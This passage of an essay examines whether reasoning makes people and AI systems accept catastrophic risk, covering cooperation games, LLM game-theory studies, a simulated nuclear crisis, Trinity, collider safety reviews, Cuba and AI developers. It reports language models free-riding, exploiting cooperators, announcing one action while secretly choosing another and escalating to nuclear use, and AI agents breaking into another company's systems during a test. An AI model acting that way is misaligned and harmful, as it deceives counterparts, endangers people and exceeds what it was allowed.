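With an uncertain threshold, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Such a chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 as a direct payment. It is worth €2 to the group of ten, so each player has a selfish reason not to buy chips that would benefit the group. In the condition where only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and then bought 77. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss,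 and all four suffered it anyway.

Better reasoning wouldn't have saved those groups, because buying fewer chips was the correct selfish choice. Many students were less selfish than the theory predicts. Well over a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which together cost €1 and returned only €0.50 to the buyer, but this was too little to affect whether the catastrophe happened.

More precise information about the threshold might have saved them. With these payoffs, a selfish player has a reason to buy the last few chips only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, and here they spanned 100. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that behaviour changes sharply around such a dividing line. Research that slightly narrows a wide range may therefore have no effect, but a little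 more precision near the line could restore cooperation.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people contribute more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. It is less clear how much it helps to know the probability of each possible threshold, which nobody knows for most existential risks. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups with this information did better in some studies, but that other studies found no significant difference.

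### Language models that reason for longer

Researchers can change how much a language model reasons before it answers, which is easier than making a person more rational. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a game in which four players each have 100 points. A player can keep the points or put them into a fund that doubles them and divides them equally among all four. Contributing all 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so a player always finishes a single round with more by keeping them, but everyone ends up with 200 if they all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

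OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, the rate fell to 33%, and five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and then answer again cut cooperation by about 58%.

These instructions may not have been neutral. In one trial, GPT-4o itself divided the problem into five steps, and the last step included ensuring its self-interest. A request to think again may also imply that the first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado therefore also compared models from four developers with versions designed to reason at length. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-shot games.

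| Without and with extended reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared fund |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but the size of the fall varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with extended reasoning turned on or off, and it shows the smallest fall relative to the starting rate. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without extended reasoning. Training evidently affects cooperation a great deal, and may explain some of the differences between the other pairs.

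The prompt also gave the models no goal, such as earning as many points as possible or helping the group, and it described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. Keeping the points is the right choice for a selfish player in a single game, but nothing in the prompt makes selfishness the rational choice. Extra reasoning seems to have changed which goal some of the models pursued, as well as how well they pursued it.

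Li and Shirado then had groups play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o models gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that full cooperation would have added. Groups of four o1 models cooperated only about 20% of the time and gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at first but less in later rounds, while o1 came to cooperate more, and the group's overall rate settled below 50%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting its cooperation, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall.

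In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a fund that multiplied contributions by 1.6. Before contributing, a copy could join a group whose members had 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Without punishment, each member would get 40 tokens a round if everyone contributed nothing and 52 if everyone contributed fully.

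| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The paper's title fits o1-mini, which often gave free-riding as its reason for contributing nothing. It fits o3-mini less well. Contributions rose as that model reasoned more, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found. But payoffs fell, and at the highest setting they were lower than if everyone had contributed nothing. The copies also punished more relative to how much they rewarded, which probably explains part of the loss. The highest setting had only one run, so another run might have come out differently. Still, the results don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes language models less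 cooperative.

The table also doesn't separate the effects of reasoning from those of other differences between models. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when the researchers changed the payoffs and wording. This makes it less likely that the difference came from one particular prompt, but doesn't show that reasoning caused it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, control of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

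Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

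GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in open-ended games and 75% in games with a deadline. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons on the final turn, citing its restraint over many earlier turns. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the change may partly reflect other features of those scenarios.

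Gemini built a reputation for unpredictability and explicitly referred to the "rationality of irrationality", an idea close to the one Kavka found in Schelling. Its rivals found it hard to predict, but it won only a third of its games against them, so the reputation doesn't seem to have helped it much.

The experiment shows that these models could analyse an opponent carefully and still escalate. The rules may have encouraged escalation, since every game had a winner and a nuclear strike could bring victory. A leader who cared about surviving the war would face different incentives. The experiment can't show whether more reasoning makes such crises safer or more dangerous, because all the models had to reason in the same three stages.

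### One-shot games and repeated games

More intelligent people cooperated more in Proto's experiment, while most of the reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested cooperated much less. The results differ partly because the strongest results for the models come from one-shot games, where defecting earns more. Proto's players expected to meet the same partner again, so a selfish player could gain by cooperating.

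This doesn't explain why o1 did so badly over ten rounds. In that game, keeping your points while the other three contribute gains you 50 points once, but loses you 100 in every later round if the others then stop contributing. A selfish player whose partners would respond this way should contribute if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Li and Shirado didn't announce that the game would continue, but this became apparent as the rounds went on, and groups of o1 still failed to build cooperation. So "calculated greed" describes the one-shot results well, but in the repeated game o1's calculations didn't serve its own interest.

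Players can also retaliate more precisely in the two-player game, where withholding cooperation hurts only the defector. In a group of four, it also hurts the members who contributed, which makes cooperation harder to sustain for both people and machines. Most existential risks involve more than two parties, so the two-player results probably overstate how easily the parties would cooperate.

Real dangers can resemble either kind of game. Governments deal with each other year after year, but a race for a decisive technology may have a last round, and if a gamble with extinction fails, nobody is left to retaliate. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines at least fits the idea that restraint becomes less reliable when there is no later round to protect.

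These findings should not be applied to later language models without new tests. Even among the models tested, cooperation rates with extended reasoning ranged from 0% to 96% in the same prisoner's dilemma.

### Stakes too small for ruin

The games are better evidence about incentives than about extinction. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory depends on how the cost of a contribution compares with the contributor's gain from it, and that comparison can be the same for €15 as for €1 trillion. Their experiment can therefore test whether an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation, and the theory correctly predicted the main outcome, whether groups would avoid the loss.

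But nobody in these games could be ruined. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that no one would end up out of pocket, and Milinski's players could lose only money they had just received. So the players' choices reveal little about how much risk people would accept if they could lose everything they cared about. Fear might make leaders more careful than students, but leaders may also expect much larger personal gains from taking the risk. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

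The probabilities also differ greatly. Milinski's players faced a 10% to 90% chance of loss, while Goetz's examples involve risks of around one in a million. If each of Barrett and Dannenberg's 40 groups had taken a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that none of them suffered the loss would have been 99.996%. An experiment can ask people whether they would take such a risk, but participants who took it would almost never experience the loss. People who took it repeatedly would almost always gain from it, and might learn to ignore a danger that could kill everyone the first time it occurred.

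## Historical cases of knowingly accepted catastrophic risk

Laboratory games cannot put everyone's life at risk, but a few real decision-makers have thought that their choices might. The best-known case is the first atomic bomb test, which Goetz used to show that sensible people accept small risks of extinction.

### Trinity and three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to continue because Germany might build a bomb first, and to calculate the risk in the meantime. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July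 1945.

The three-in-a-million figure comes from an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck fourteen years later. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck then wrote that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". So three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the estimate was an unstated number just below it. Retellings tend to confuse the two. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

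No known calculation could have produced such an estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan that he had looked at the problem soon after Teller raised it and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later studied it in more detail and reported the results with Cloyd Marvin and Teller in 1946. The reaction can spread only if it releases more energy than hot electrons radiate away, and they found that it would not, even on very pessimistic assumptions. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs of the time could produce in a large enough volume of air.

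*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report gives no probability and no basis for deriving one. The report does admit that its argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis, and that the fire might conceivably spread in some way the report does not consider.

Bethe spent decades denying the story. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". These explanations don't fit together well, because one blames Buck and the other blames Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that portrayed him as willing to risk the planet. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen the calculations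 and was still worried years later. That would explain why Compton remembered a close call that the physicists at Los Alamos did not.

Bethe's wording was sometimes softer. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins" but wanted a detailed study before any test of an improved one. He reasoned that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to around a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars reach about 20 million, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel.

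Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which taken literally forbids any risk at all. His limit of three in a million was less strict. If the limit was sincere and he thought the bomb would make defeat ten percentage points less likely, it implies that he considered extinction about 33,000 times as bad as defeat, though there is no sign that he ever did this calculation.

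The Trinity test is weak evidence that rational people gamble with extinction. By 1945, the physicists who knew the calculations believed the test could not ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether it would. Compton and Oppenheimer did continue the project in 1942 without knowing whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but continuing was safe as long as they were prepared to stop before the test.

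### Colliders and flawed arguments

In 1999 the public began to worry that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, could destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to report on the risk, so the institution that wanted to run the experiment chose the people who would judge its safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a 2016 legal study, notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, a competing European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

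Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider might create a black hole, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, with the collapse spreading at the speed of light. It might also produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything around it into more of the same. A dangerous strangelet would need several unlikely properties at once, including a negative charge. The Moon's survival was also evidence against such disasters, since fast iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10^28 times.

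Jaffe and his co-authors declined to say how much risk would be acceptable, because they thought the physics ruled out any danger worth considering. According to Kent, however, the first version of their paper said that a risk bound of around 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a claim they withdrew after he criticised it. He believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of that version.

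A second group of physicists calculated that the chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But over that time, equal to 50 million ten-year runs, their bound would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. These able scientists made a mistake in adding up the risk, not in the physics.

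Kent also calculated how many expected deaths the bounds allow. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120, and Jaffe's most cautious revised bound, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. He argued that consistency with the rules on radiation would require a risk of no more than about 10^−15 a year, even if future generations were given no weight. But a bound is the highest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk may be far smaller or zero. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had found several ways the bounds might fail, but none affected the theoretical arguments that such strangelets don't exist.

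CERN's management commissioned similar reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. It calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10^31 across the visible universe. Goetz's figure of 1 in 10^31 for the risk appears to come from this count of natural experiments, which is not a probability of disaster.

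The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete because the particles they create usually move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while some of those created in a collider would be slow enough to stay. Ellis and his co-authors therefore also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and have survived for billions of years.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. The full probability is

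P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's estimate would barely reduce the total.

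Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One of the RHIC safety arguments had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study, suggests the chance of an error in the LHC assessment may be as high as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

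Nuclear physicists had already made such a mistake when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant theory but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

One objection is that an unsound argument might overstate the risk instead of understating it. Ord and his co-authors reply that when a report's estimate is close to zero, the true risk can hardly be lower. Another objection is that nobody could prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord's team answers that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

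The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The next table shows how much the result changes with this estimate, using the paper's figure of 6.5 billion for the world population.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk from flaws | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
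| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Ord and his co-authors admit that we have very little idea what values belong in the second column. They conclude that the LHC's safety report should not be treated as final, which is reasonable, but their argument gives much stronger grounds for doubting tiny estimates than for thinking a collider is dangerous. If the same argument is applied to Trinity with the figures in the first row, the risk of igniting the atmosphere would have been one in a million, below Compton's limit but well above Bethe's "impossible".

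The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The safety case for the LHC has this structure. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter.

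The people who approved the colliders thought the danger was negligible, so they didn't think they were trading a small chance of extinction for knowledge. Their critics doubted that anyone could be so sure. More careful reasoning could narrow that disagreement, and in this case it improved the safety arguments.

### Cuba and Petrov

Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis believed the danger was large. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy ordered a naval blockade anyway, because he thought accepting the missiles would weaken America's position, particularly in Berlin.

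If the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of causing war, four such crises would have about an 80% chance of causing at least one war. But Kennedy's figure was a recollection, not a calculation he used to decide, and war would not necessarily have caused extinction.

Kennedy did show restraint. His military chiefs wanted air strikes, but he chose a blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy didn't retaliate. He also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

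But neither leader fully controlled events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the plane without Moscow's approval. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, later credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

The most famous lucky escape was on the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were trying to force to the surface with small explosive charges. In the popular account, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, refused to agree. This account comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, another officer on the submarine, who gave it decades later. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of it, and nobody knows how close the captain came to firing. But it is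 well established that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and that the Americans pursuing it didn't know this.

Popular accounts also simplify Stanislav Petrov's case. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Still, he later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

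Petrov removed one possible cause of a nuclear war at a very tense time. We can't tell how likely that war was, though people often say he prevented it on his own. He had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors could have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet leaders could never have decided to launch on the evidence of a single system. Russia has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair.

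Calculation, restraint and luck all mattered in these cases. Kennedy and Petrov both reasoned sensibly from poor information, but Kennedy's reasoning could not have stopped a submarine captain he knew almost nothing about. Governments had accepted that kind of danger years earlier, when they adopted policies that gave frightened people control of nuclear weapons.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's coin

Sam Bankman-Fried came closer than anyone in these cases to endorsing the reasoning that worried Goetz. In a 2022 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would keep playing a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the second Earth really doubled the total value. Each round raises expected value by 2%, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1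 in 840. When Cowen pointed out that repeated play would lead to destruction, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

He had defended a similar attitude to money on Twitter in 2020, writing that he would bet far more than Kelly's rule recommends on a gamble with a high expected return, because his utility was close to linear in wealth. He planned to give most of his money away, and thought that good causes could use the last billion dollars almost as well as the first.

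FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, when it couldn't repay its customers. Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, had used billions of dollars of their deposits. A jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for deceiving people, not for taking risks, so his case isn't simply one of a risky bet that lost. Maximising expected value doesn't require anyone to tell customers that their money is safe while lending it to a trading firm. A sincere maximiser would also have counted the customers' losses and the damage to the causes he supported if the truth came out. Many people have committed similar frauds without following any theory of decision-making.

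The theory that one should maximise expected value may have contributed to the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda, testified that he had talked of being willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as heads would make it more than twice as good. Someone who believes this has less reason than most people to keep money in reserve. But his customers had not agreed to his attitude to risk, and they would lose their savings if he was wrong. This one case can't separate the effect of the theory from that of dishonesty or bad bookkeeping, but it shows that someone in charge of other people's money can hold the theory without the caution that most of its defenders would add.

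### Building AI while warning about it

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". All three companies have continued to build more powerful systems.

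Compared with Compton's limit, 25% is an enormous risk to accept. These executives may think the benefits justify it, as some of Jones's planners would. But Amodei's figure covers AI from every developer, and his decision should depend on how much risk his own company adds or removes. If he thought the risk would rise to 27% if Anthropic closed, he would see the company as reducing the danger. If its presence makes other developers move faster, however, it may be increasing the danger. The 25% figure doesn't show which is true, and executives have an obvious motive to believe that their own company makes things safer.

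Competition better explains what the companies have asked for. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. This is roughly what we would expect from the race models, because evaluators reduce a company's lead only a little, while slowing down alone could reduce it a great deal.

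Developers can still pause despite competition, however. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, during a test. In September, after further incidents, it paused more of the work on its most capable models. These pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay when the danger is visible and clearly its own responsibility. They give less reason to expect a pause before a disaster that comes without warning, because both followed incidents.

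Some developers disagree that the risk is serious. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the fear of AI taking over the world as "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. People who think this aren't knowingly accepting any risk of extinction, much like the physicists at Brookhaven. But some companies continue even though their own leaders have signed warnings about the risk. Their main reason seems to be competition, combined with a belief that the technology will arrive anyway and that they would handle it better than their rivals.

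### The cases nobody can study

Humanity's survival in all these cases does not show that the risks were small. Imagine 100 worlds that each take ten gambles, with a 20% chance of extinction each time. About 11 will survive, and historians in each of them will find ten successes out of ten, just as they would if the gambles had been safe. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is any evidence of safety, since people are more likely to exist in the first place if the risks were low.

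Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this point to the collider safety arguments. Even if natural disasters typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to ask about the risk would live in a region that had escaped by chance so far. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that such disasters are rare. The survival of other planets and old stars is better evidence, because most of them could have been destroyed without killing us.

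This doesn't help with a collapse of empty space, which would reach us as soon as we could see it. For that risk, Tegmark and Bostrom considered when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They argued that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, which puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

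*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* replies that this contains a fundamental error. The inference works only if a disaster can ruin a region before its planets form, which isn't true of most of the disasters they discuss. Hostile robots, for example, would probably look for planets that already exist. Ord and his co-authors nevertheless regard the original point as a flaw in the RHIC safety case, and note that the collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected it.

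Tegmark and Bostrom's bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases, which have no natural equivalent. For these we have to rely on smaller failures that leave survivors. A limited nuclear war would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is some evidence that the yearly risk is not very high, but it is much weaker evidence about a war that would kill everybody. False alarms and failed predictions are also useful because people survive them. Physicists could learn more about the reliability of their calculations from Castle Bravo, where they were wrong and survived, than from Trinity, where the atmosphere didn't burn.
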